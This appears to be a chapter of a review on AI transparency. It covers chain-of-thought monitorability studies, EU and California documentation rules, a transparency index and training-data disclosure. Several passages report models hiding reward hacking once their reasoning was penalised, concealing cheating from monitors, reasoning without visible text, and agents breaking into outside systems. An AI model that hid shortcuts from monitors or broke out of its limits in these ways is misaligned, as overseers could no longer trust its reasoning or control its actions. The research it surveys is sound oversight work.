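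Low accuracy, extra compute and untested scale are different problems for a developer. A developer can often make up for lower accuracy by training longer, which uses more compute. The estimate for weight-sparse models is already expressed as extra compute, and a factor of 100 or more is prohibitive for nearly any product. Nobody can yet state the factor for Steerling. Guide Labs could find it by training the same model without the concept module and recording how much less compute it needs to reach the same loss. A full pre-training run would be expensive, taking about three weeks on 320 chips, but it would measure the factor better than any comparison with other companies' models.

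Larger models might behave differently, so money alone doesn't remove the uncertainty about scale. The concept module would make up less than 1% of a frontier model only if 33,000 concepts were still enough, and a more capable model may need finer distinctions than the list contains. Current frontier models also go through long reinforcement learning, which rewards results and could push useful information into the unlabelled channels. Steerling was post-trained only to imitate good answers, and the overlap between its labelled and unknown concepts still increased.

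## Written reasoning as a form of transparency

Developers accepted worse performance from Steerling and the weight-sparse models so that people could read parts of them. By contrast, developers add a chain of thought to improve performance. A model that writes out its steps usually does better on hard problems, as Gemma 4 31B did on GIM, and people can also read the steps. So accuracy and visible text have tended to increase together. But the text may leave out what a reader wants to know, and some ways of making models better or cheaper also make the text less informative.

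### Why writing out steps helps

A transformer can do only so much in sequence before it produces a token. In the largest K2-Horizon model, information passes through 61 layers, and each layer can build only on results from lower layers, at the current position or earlier ones. Once the model writes a token, though, that token enters at the bottom like any other text, and all 61 layers can build on it. If a model with L layers writes n tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain of dependent layers grows from L to

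$$(n+1)\,L$$

which for 61 layers and 200 written tokens is 12,261.

Suppose a model has to calculate the daily dose for a patient who weighs 154 pounds and needs 1.5 milligrams per kilogram twice a day. If it writes that 154 pounds is 70 kilograms, it can use 70 when generating later tokens. It can then write that 70 × 1.5 = 105 and double that to get 210 milligrams.

If a task needs more sequential work than a model's layers can do, the model has to do some of it in the chain of thought, which gives people who oversee models a reason to read that text. But leaving a blood thinner out of a medical summary doesn't take that much work. The model can do it without writing any reasoning down, so the chain of thought may contain no trace of the omission.

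Written reasoning may serve a reader badly even when the model needs it to reach an answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) treats the chain of thought as an intermediate result, like the lists of numbers passed between layers, but in words. Training shapes it to produce outputs that score well, so it may lack details that never affected the score but that a reader needs for another purpose, such as spotting misconduct.

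### Four properties of visible reasoning

It is easy to assume that a model is easier to oversee if people can see its reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that this assumption mixes up four properties, each of which needs its own evidence. Applied to the hospital's summary, they look like this:

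| Property | Question about the missing blood thinner | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Can the hospital read the chain of thought? | Access to the text |
| Faithfulness | Do the written steps match the computation behind the omission? | The model's activity encodes the step, and changing that activity changes the output |
| Localisability | Can researchers find a small part of the model that caused the omission? | Changing that part changes the behaviour predictably |
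| Monitorability | Can a reader detect that a drug is missing? | The reader beats a simple baseline on new cases |

Monitorability depends on the reader. A pharmacist might notice a dubious step that a small language model would miss. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute uses the word more broadly, to include what people can learn from a system's actions and other evidence as well as from its text.

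### Two case studies

Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-14B, an open-weight reasoning model, to analyse 200 pieces of code for security flaws. They then used probes on the model's internal activity to detect whether its reasoning contained a given step, such as identifying a flaw. The probes scored 0.84 to 0.98, where guessing would score 0.5. This is weak evidence that the reasoning was faithful, because the researchers recorded the activity while the model reread its own reasoning, and classifiers given only the text did about as well.

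Intervening on the model gave somewhat better evidence. Suppressing the direction that one probe relied on changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. The internal signal therefore seems to affect the answer, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.051).

A jury of three OpenAI models then received the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. Its labels matched the human labels 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have matched 53% of the time. Across DeepSeek-14B and two larger models, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

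In one case, the model wrote that hidden null characters, which mark the end of text in the C programming language, would make a program reserve too little memory. The jury accepted this unanimously. But the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character, so the supposed flaw doesn't exist. The jury had enough information to see this, and two people with the same material agreed with each other moderately well. The error was the jury's, so more faithful reasoning wouldn't have prevented it. Judging a technical analysis is also harder than noticing that a model plans to cheat, so the result is only weak evidence about how well monitors notice such plans.

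In the other case study, by contrast, the reader succeeded. Li and colleagues took 398 multiple-choice questions and added a claim that an expert favoured a particular wrong answer. DeepSeek-14B chose that answer 112 times, including 48 times when it had answered correctly without the hint. For instance, it correctly linked a speech by Pope Urban II to pilgrimage, but switched to trade routes when the prompt mentioned a "Stanford professor" who preferred that answer. The reader, a monitoring model, correctly sorted 22 cases by whether the hint had swayed the answer.

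That perfect score shows less than it seems to, because the monitor could have earned it without reading any reasoning. It knew the right answers, and every swayed case ended in the hinted answer while every other case ended in the right one, so comparing the final answer with the answer key would have worked just as well. A hospital wouldn't have such a key for its summaries, since it wouldn't need the model if it did.

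Li and colleagues also searched inside the model for the cause. They copied activity from a run without the hint into a run with it, and calculated how much of the model's preference for the right answer came back:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{hinted}}}$$

Here m is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the hinted one. If m is 4 without the hint, −2 with it and 1 after the copying, the copying has restored half of the drop, so R is 0.5. An initial scan found promising locations, but none of the seven tests established that copying restored more in swayed cases than in comparison cases. The cause may be spread across the model, or the methods may be too crude to find it.

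The researchers propose that anyone making a claim about written reasoning should state which steps in the argument they tested and which they assumed. On their evidence, a university using this model as a tutor could flag swayed answers on questions like these, but it should not present the reasoning to students as an account of how the model reached its answer.

### What models leave out

In the hint experiment, 73% of a small set of traces mentioned the expert, so about a quarter left out something that had probably changed the answer. Even a trace that mentions the expert may be unfaithful, because the model could misdescribe how much the endorsement mattered. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) had already studied such omissions in an earlier generation of models.

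How often a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer also depends on the kind of influence and on training. Much of the concern is about reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, used GPT-4o to read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, as it wrote code. Reading the reasoning could catch far more reward hacking than watching only actions and outputs.

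Developers can penalise a model whenever its reasoning reveals a shortcut. OpenAI found that light training of this kind made models more capable and better behaved. Heavier training risks teaching the model to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning as well. The run was not used in any released product. According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

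Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the 26%, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. This evidence comes from only one pair of small runs, but Google gives it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

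### Reasoning that never becomes text

Reasoning text can become less informative even if a developer does nothing to change it directly, because the model may no longer need to write out its steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks this through "no-CoT capability", meaning how well a model performs when it can't write out steps. Lower perplexity before post-training and some architectural changes both improve this capability.

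*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models which predict text better before post-training can also do more without written reasoning afterwards. Because perplexity is a measure of accuracy, this is a more direct conflict between transparency and accuracy than the one over rewards. A developer can avoid applying a penalty to the reasoning, but can hardly choose to make its model worse at prediction.

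Developers can also choose architectures that let a model do more reasoning without writing it down. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes each token. If the largest K2-Horizon model looped its 61 layers four times, it could do 244 layers of sequential work per token with no extra parameters or text, and it would pass only lists of numbers from one loop to the next. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer (draganover). *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that safety researchers had noticed in September 2026 that Astra seemed to do less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned against a race toward models that cannot be monitored.

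OpenAI's other indicator is controllability, or how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request. A model with little control over its reasoning text would have trouble keeping anything out of it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found low controllability across frontier models and called this reassuring. By November, the company had reported that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase controllability. Cheng adds that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control, which nobody knew when it was released because the test didn't exist yet.

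A model's ability to solve problems without writing out its steps and its ability to disguise its reasoning are only indirect indicators of monitorability, because a model may not use either ability. OpenAI calls both indicators imperfect, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor. Tests of unreleased models support that forecast. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

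### The price of keeping reasoning readable

Written reasoning costs money because every token takes computing power, so developers train models to keep it short. Anwar and colleagues trained OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b this way, rewarding correct answers reached with shorter reasoning. A language model then gave each chain of thought two ratings from 0 to 4, one for whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output and one for whether a person could understand it. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings, so a complete but barely legible chain rated 4 and 1 would score 2.

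They next tried to repair the damage by rewarding chains that help to predict the output. For a prompt x, the model writes n chains z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output, and chain i earns

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\ln p(o_i \mid x, z_i) - \ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} p(o_i \mid x, z_k)\right)\right]$$

where |oᵢ| is the length of the output in tokens. Suppose there are two chains and the output is one token long. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after the other, the reward is ln(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47. If it has a probability of 0.8 after both, the reward is zero, because the chain made no difference. The training concentrates on the least informative chains. It also penalises changes in which outputs follow from a given chain, to discourage the model from giving ordinary words a private meaning.

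| Test | Score before shortening | Score after | Share of loss recovered | Share of token savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.480 | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.958 | 3.872 | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.628 | 23.6% | 72.5% |

If shortening had cut a typical reasoning chain from 1,000 tokens to 500, the repaired model would write about 600 on the science test. Anwar and colleagues report that accuracy on MMLU-Pro and AIME stayed the same or improved. The drawback was therefore a modest amount of extra text, though the repair was partial and the original losses weren't large.

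A chain could also earn this reward by including the answer early, which would help predict the output without explaining it. The ratings suggest that the repaired chains did more than this, since they contained more of the necessary reasoning.

A harder test used a small model that the researchers had trained until its reasoning concealed failed attempts at programming tasks. A monitor reading the reasoning initially caught 1.4% of the cheating. After training with the new reward, it caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Lengthening the reasoning by the same amount without the new reward raised detection to only 3.9%. The model trained with the reward also solved more tasks honestly than the other versions tested. Part of the improvement in detection may come from changed behaviour, because the method can lead a model to replace a strategy instead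 of revealing it.

By the best available figures, improving the text that a model writes sacrifices little accuracy. Those figures don't cover the larger sacrifice of giving up designs that let a model reason without text. To measure that loss, a developer could train two models on the same data with the same computing power, one looped and one not, let both write out their steps, and compare their accuracy. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, holds that, whatever the result of such a comparison, gains in capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

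### Who gets to read it

Developers can usually read everything their models write, but users often can't. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the chain of thought and kept the raw version private, citing competitive advantage as one reason. A rival can train its own model to imitate another model's reasoning, and DeepSeek has since shown how well this works by training smaller models on the output of its R1 model.

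OpenAI also had a safety reason. It wanted to leave the reasoning untrained so that its staff could monitor it, and it didn't want to show users text that it hadn't trained to be presentable. Google's accident makes this argument more persuasive than it may have looked in 2024. If a developer polishes the reasoning because users will see it, the text may become less faithful for everyone who reads it, including the developer's staff.

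Developers differ in how much of a model's reasoning they let users read. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning in full in January 2025. Anthropic showed the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then began summarising longer chains with Claude 4 in May 2025. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b can see every token it writes. Some models, such as Olmo 3 Instruct, answer directly without writing out their reasoning first.

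A summary is a poor substitute for the full reasoning when a reader is looking for mistakes. Li and colleagues warn that summarising can remove hesitation, backtracking and self-correction, and make the reasoning look more coherent than it was, although they didn't test this. If the hospital's model had written that it was unsure whether warfarin was paused or stopped, a summary might well omit that line, even though it would be the most useful one in the chain.

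Users who see only summaries depend on the developer to monitor the full text and report how well that works. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls readable reasoning a fragile opportunity and urges developers to consider how their decisions affect it, evaluate monitorability, and report the results. Constantin notes that under the EU's code of practice, developers file these results with the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models.

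## Documenting a model that cannot be inspected

Developers who can't explain a model's computation can still document what they built the model for, how they trained it, which tests they ran, where it failed and what they have changed since the last version.

Suppose the developer of the hospital's summariser reports testing the model on 400 discharge records and finding that 12 of the summaries left out a drug the patient was taking. The hospital can then expect such omissions in about 3% of summaries, with a 95% interval of 1.7% to 5.2%, although it still won't know why the blood thinner disappeared. If the developer had published only "3%", the hospital couldn't have worked out the interval. The hospital also needs to know which version the developer tested and where the records came from, because its own records may be harder to summarise.

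Notes on how developers built a model can also reveal problems that tests miss. Hospitals might have known not to use the pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk to decide who gets treatment if a note had said that the patients in the training data had all received the usual treatment. But somebody would have had to see why the patients' treatment mattered, and developers can't document failures they haven't noticed.

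### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document giving a model's intended uses, its data and its test results, broken down by factors such as age and sex. Their examples were a program that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects abusive comments. Nobody can list the uses of a language model the way the makers of such narrow tools can, and people usually use a language model through a product with hidden instructions, filters and tools. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, which also covered dangerous abilities and the safeguards around the model. System cards can now run to more than 100 pages, but a long document may still lack basic facts. Wan and colleagues gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model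 itself, such as its size and architecture, although many of them publish model cards or technical reports.

### What the EU requires, and who sees it

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the EU's main law on AI, justifies the law partly by the fact that people often can't find out why an AI system made a decision. Yet for general-purpose models, the category that includes language models, the Act doesn't require developers to make the computation understandable. Article 53 requires them to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These are the minimum entitlements of each group of readers:

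| Information | Regulators, on request | Companies building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, release date, licence, acceptable uses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training method and reasons for the main design choices | Yes | No | No |
| Results of the developer's own tests | Yes | No | No |
| Computing power and energy used in training | Yes | No | No |
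| Summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Companies building on the model must also receive enough information to understand its abilities and limitations, but the Act doesn't list test results among the things they must get. A hospital that buys a finished summariser isn't building on the model, so these rules entitle it only to the information in the last row. It has to get everything else from its supplier.

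The Act comes closest to addressing interpretability in an annex that calls for a description of the relevance of the model's different parameters "as applicable". That qualifier exempts developers from describing each parameter individually, which nobody could do for the 379 billion parameters of the largest K2-Horizon model.

Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice, which includes a form for the technical documentation. The form lists who may see each item. For example, developers must give regulators the number of parameters to at least two significant figures, but need only give companies building on the model a range. Signatories agree to answer those companies' requests within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, and to keep old versions of the form for ten years. The code encourages them to consider publishing some of the form.

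The Act places further duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. They must test these models for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Under the code, they send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model, and publish a summary only as far as that helps to assess or reduce the risks.

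Training the largest K2-Horizon model took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations before post-training, a quarter of the threshold. The Act exempts open-source models below the threshold from the duties to regulators and to companies building on them, if the licence is free enough and the parameters, architecture and instructions for use are public. A fully open model can therefore require less paperwork than a closed one of the same size.

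### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers far fewer developers but requires them to publish more. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 40 times as many as were used to train K2-Horizon. When developers release such a model, they must publish its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use.

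Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that describes how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and they must follow it. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. They send other information only to the state's Office of Emergency Services, including summaries of the risks from models they use internally and reports of critical safety incidents, which are normally due within 15 days. Companies may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details from what they publish, but they must keep the full text for five years.

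The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A summariser that leaves out blood thinners would probably never appear in these reports, because each omission affects only one patient.

There is a good case for some private reporting, because regulators can receive details that would help thieves or rivals if made public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that commitments and laws increasingly favour private disclosure. The non-profit, which several large AI companies founded, reviewed how 13 organisations report what happens after a model's release. The leading organisations had made significant progress on sharing how people use their models. Progress on reporting incidents and policy violations was moderate among the leaders and limited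 elsewhere, so the public still doesn't know how common serious incidents are.

### Scoring what companies publish

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index covers only public information. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover the resources that went into a model, such as data and computing power (34), the model and its release (30), and its use and effects (36). Seven of the 13 companies submitted reports on themselves, and Wan and colleagues compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two team members scored every indicator separately, agreed 89.4% of the time, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Companies could then contest their scores or supply more information, which raised scores by 9.7 points on average.

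IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37.

The "capabilities taxonomy" indicator shows how the scoring works and why the decline is hard to interpret. Until 2024, a company earned the point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. A developer could have written that its model "summarises, translates and answers questions". In 2025 the company had to list the capabilities it trained for in post-training. The same sentence would no longer earn the point, because readers can't tell from it whether the developer aimed for these abilities or merely noticed them. "We used reinforcement learning to improve coding and mathematics" would be the right kind of answer. Seven of the 13 companies earned the point, which adds 7/13,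 or 0.54, to the average score.

If all 13 would have passed under the old rule, the stricter wording alone lowered the average by 0.46 points. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025. The team wrote 55 new ones and derived 36 from old ones. If each of those 36 had become harder by the same amount as in this example, the average would have fallen by nearly 17 points without any company disclosing less. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that new rules could explain a decline of this size.

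The set of companies scored also changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, lists four companies that it had never scored before: DeepSeek (which scored 32), Alibaba (26), xAI and Midjourney. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49. But some companies did become more secretive. For example, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024, but none of these in 2025.

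A company can score highly without making its information easy to use. For the six companies that didn't submit reports, an AI agent found relevant material that the human team had overlooked on an average of 13 indicators per company. A hospital's purchasing department would probably overlook more than these specialists did. Companies can also earn some points by stating that they lack the information and naming the supplier that has it, which is honest but still leaves the reader without the information.

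### Who can check a document

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. Even with the code and prompts, outsiders couldn't check everything in a typical system card. Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that rigorous audits need more than the ability to send a model questions. They distinguished that ability from access to the model's internals and access to the company's records.

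Anyone who can use the summariser can check the 3% omission rate by running their own records through it. Outside testing is cheap and works on the product that patients depend on, but it is much weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability.

An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for the ability directly, for example by training the model a little further to see whether it emerges, or by using probes. Anyone with enough computing power can do this with an open-weight model. But the results are only as reliable as the interpretability methods, and no one can read a company's decisions from a model's parameters.

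Only company records can show whether a developer left out bad results, because neither a leaderboard nor the winning model shows how many private versions the company tested. An auditor would need the test logs, the training code or staff who are willing to talk. But the company wrote the records, so an auditor who has only records can't tell whether the model behaves as described. Audits work best with access to both the records and the model.

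Few outsiders get that much access. Five of the 13 companies name the outside parties they hire to evaluate risks, and only Amazon and IBM disclose whether they give outsiders special access and to how many. The AI Office has stronger rights, at least in law. It can demand documents and evaluate a model through its ordinary interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.

### The AI Office starts asking

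The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

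The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Until then, Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative. The Office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on someone else's model. A firm can now report a supplier that won't hand over the required documentation.

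Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine.

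Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent requests to both companies after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Over the summer, agents running on their models had broken into outside organisations' systems. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the doubt is over whether it covers models that escape from a test environment.

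Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Act is "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents. But the AI Office may struggle to check what it receives. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

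### Formality or pressure

Companies can satisfy a documentation duty without disclosing much. Most of what California requires from every frontier developer, such as languages and types of output, would appear on a product page anyway. The duty to follow a published framework is stricter, but it encourages vague promises, which are hard to break. Voluntary documentation depends on companies' willingness to provide it, which has declined. In 2024, 74% of the companies that the index team contacted agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025.

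Asking companies specific questions has led them to disclose more. In the 2024 index, companies published new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and some set up internal procedures for preparing it. By the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had promised the US government to protect their models' parameters had published nothing about how they did so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues report that some did so because of the index. The two groups of companies differ, so the figures don't measure how much disclosure improved.

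This is decent evidence that documentation requirements change what companies disclose, but there is much less evidence that they change how companies build or test models. A company that has to publish an omission rate must measure it, which could lead it to fix the problem, but the index doesn't track whether companies do so. The EU's requests are too recent to settle the question.

Documenting a model takes staff time and requires companies to give up some secrecy, but it doesn't make the model's predictions less accurate. Companies had four to six weeks to collect answers for the index from their teams, and one declined because its team was too busy. Secrecy is probably the greater obstacle. Companies may regard their computing power as a competitive advantage, and publishing known risks can help people who sue them. IBM disclosed that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including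 $4 million for processing data. Of the other 12 companies, only Writer disclosed what its model cost.

Fear of helping attackers is a weaker reason for secrecy than it sounds, at least at the level of detail the index requires. Anthropic and Google cite security when they withhold other information, yet they described how they protect their parameters from theft. Companies are most secretive about their training data, earning on average only 15% of the points for its basic properties, such as size and languages, and for outside access to it.

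## Disclosing what a model was trained on

Suppose a pharmacist has written a handbook on blood thinners and wants to know whether her hospital's summariser was trained on it. The training data may contain trillions of words. Depending on what the developer discloses, she might find the answer in a description of the data, find it by searching the data, or never find out.

Written descriptions are the oldest form of disclosure. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. A datasheet explains the dataset's purpose, contents and suitable uses, how its creators collected and cleaned the data, and whether the people in it consented. A team that photographs 500 volunteers can provide all of this, but a developer that copies billions of web pages can't say who consented and may not know what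 most of the pages contain.

### From descriptions to full access

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort disclosures by what the developer provides. A developer can describe the data, answer yes-or-no queries about single documents, release part of the data, or release all of it. Descriptions may cover the data themselves (their size, sources, and how the developer cleaned them) or their supply chain, such as who collected them, under what licence, and what the people who labelled them earned.

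An author who wants to know whether a model was trained on her book would learn very little from most descriptions of training data, such as "Our data include books, some under copyright." She would learn more if the developer named the publishers it has licences with, since hers might be among them. Sometimes a date is enough. If the developer stopped collecting text in 2023 and her book came out in 2025, the book wasn't in the data.

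A yes-or-no query answers her question directly if the developer is honest and both sides mean the same thing by "in the data". For example, the data might contain a pirated scan full of misread letters, a translation, or a review that quotes two paragraphs. A search for exact matches could miss the scan and count the review.

Partial access is worse for her, though it sounds more generous. If the developer releases a random 1% of its documents, a handbook in the full data has only a 1% chance of appearing in the sample, so failing to find hers should lower a 50% suspicion to just 49.7%. The same sample would be very useful to a hospital that wants to know how much of the text is in Spanish. If 500 of 10,000 randomly chosen documents are in Spanish, the share in the full data is about 5%, with a 95% interval of 4.6% to 5.4%.

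With full access, the pharmacist can search for the book herself, count the copies and check whether the text is complete. She still won't know whether the developer was allowed to use it, because American courts haven't settled when training on copyrighted work counts as fair use.

Shen and colleagues work out the least disclosure that would serve each purpose. These are some of their pairings:

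| Purpose | What someone wants to know | Lowest level that serves it |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Did the developer license its data? | Description of the supply chain |
| Copyright | Did it use this book? | Yes-or-no queries |
| Privacy | Do the data include personal information? | Description of the data |
| Privacy | Do they include information about me? | Yes-or-no queries |
| Bias | Did the developer draw on varied sources? | Description of data and supply chain |
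| Bias | Do the data represent the people the model will serve? | A large random sample, or full access |
| Research | Did the developer remove test questions? | Description of the data |
| Research | Was this test question in the data? | Yes-or-no queries |

The last row is probably too optimistic, because an exact-match query would miss reworded test questions like those Spiesberger and colleagues found.

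Even full access to the training data may not show whether a model is biased. A developer can correct for a lopsided dataset by giving scarce examples more weight in training, and a model trained on representative data can still treat groups differently. Anyone who wants to know whether the summariser drops more drugs from Spanish records should test it on them. The data might then help explain the result.

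### What California and the EU require

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. It applies to systems released since January 2022 that Californians can use, including free ones. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the law has no threshold for company size and no general exemption for open-weight models. It does exempt systems built solely for security, for operating aircraft or for national defence.

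The European Commission issued a template in July 2025 for the public summary that the EU's AI Act requires. The left-hand column of requirements below contains all twelve of California's topics.

| Subject | California's AB 2013 | EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Sources or owners of the datasets; whether the developer bought or licensed them | Names of large public datasets; the most heavily scraped web domains; whether the developer licensed data from rights holders |
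| Size | Number of data points, in ranges if necessary | Amount of each type of data, such as text or images, in broad ranges |
| Content | Types of data points | Types of content and languages |
| Purpose | How the data serve the system's purpose | No separate item |
| Intellectual property | Whether any data have copyright, trademark or patent protection, or all are in the public domain | Steps taken to respect owners who have opted out |
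| People | Whether the data include personal information; whether they include aggregate consumer information | Whether the developer used data from its own users |
| Processing | Any cleaning or modification, and the reason for it | Steps taken to remove illegal content |
| Dates | When the developer collected the data; when it first used them | Latest date of collection; period of web scraping |
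| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used them | Whether the developer used them, and which models on the market produced them |

The list of web domains is the most specific item in either column. Developers must name the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content taken, though small companies may list fewer. If the pharmacist's publisher posts sample chapters and its site is on the list, she knows the developer copied something from the site, but not whether it copied her chapters. If the site isn't listed, the developer may still have scraped it.

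California's law covers the "sources or owners" of the datasets, but OpenAI's disclosure gives categories too broad to identify specific sources. It lists "publicly available data, data that we partner with third parties to access", material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. On intellectual property, Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's comparison of early disclosures, quotes OpenAI as listing "data that may be protected by copyright" alongside data in the public domain. OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018.

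Google published one brief statement for all its generative services, from Search to YouTube, in which it acknowledged that the datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic addressed the required topics one by one and in more detail. It said that it collects public web pages with a general-purpose crawler and that these pages "incidentally" contain personal information. But Goodwin found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified any dataset.

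These disclosures may still be legal, because nobody has defined how detailed a high-level summary must be. A company can mention all twelve topics without telling the pharmacist anything she couldn't have guessed.

### Why nobody can check a summary against the model

Outsiders who had only the trained model would struggle to show that a developer's summary was false, because some of the facts the law covers leave no trace in the parameters, such as whether the developer bought a dataset or what it paid the people who labelled it.

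The pharmacist could ask the summariser to continue a sentence from her handbook. If it can't, that proves little, because a model can memorise a passage without reproducing it on request. A correct continuation would be better evidence that the model was trained on the handbook, but not proof. Other people may have quoted the sentence, and Shen and colleagues cite experiments in which models stitched together fragments of other text to produce, word for word, passages that were not in their training data.

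Researchers also use membership inference, which compares a model's loss on a text with its loss on similar texts that can't have been in its training data. Suppose the loss on her handbook is 2.1 and the average loss on handbooks published after the model's training is 2.4. The loss on her handbook might be lower because the model was trained on it, or because the newer handbooks discuss newer drugs and are harder to predict.

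She could set a better trap in the next edition. Before printing it, she writes 1,000 nonsense phrases of the same length, picks one at random and puts it in the preface. Researchers call such a marker a canary. Later she measures the model's loss L on all 1,000 and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of unused phrases with } L \le L(\text{printed phrase})}{1000}$$

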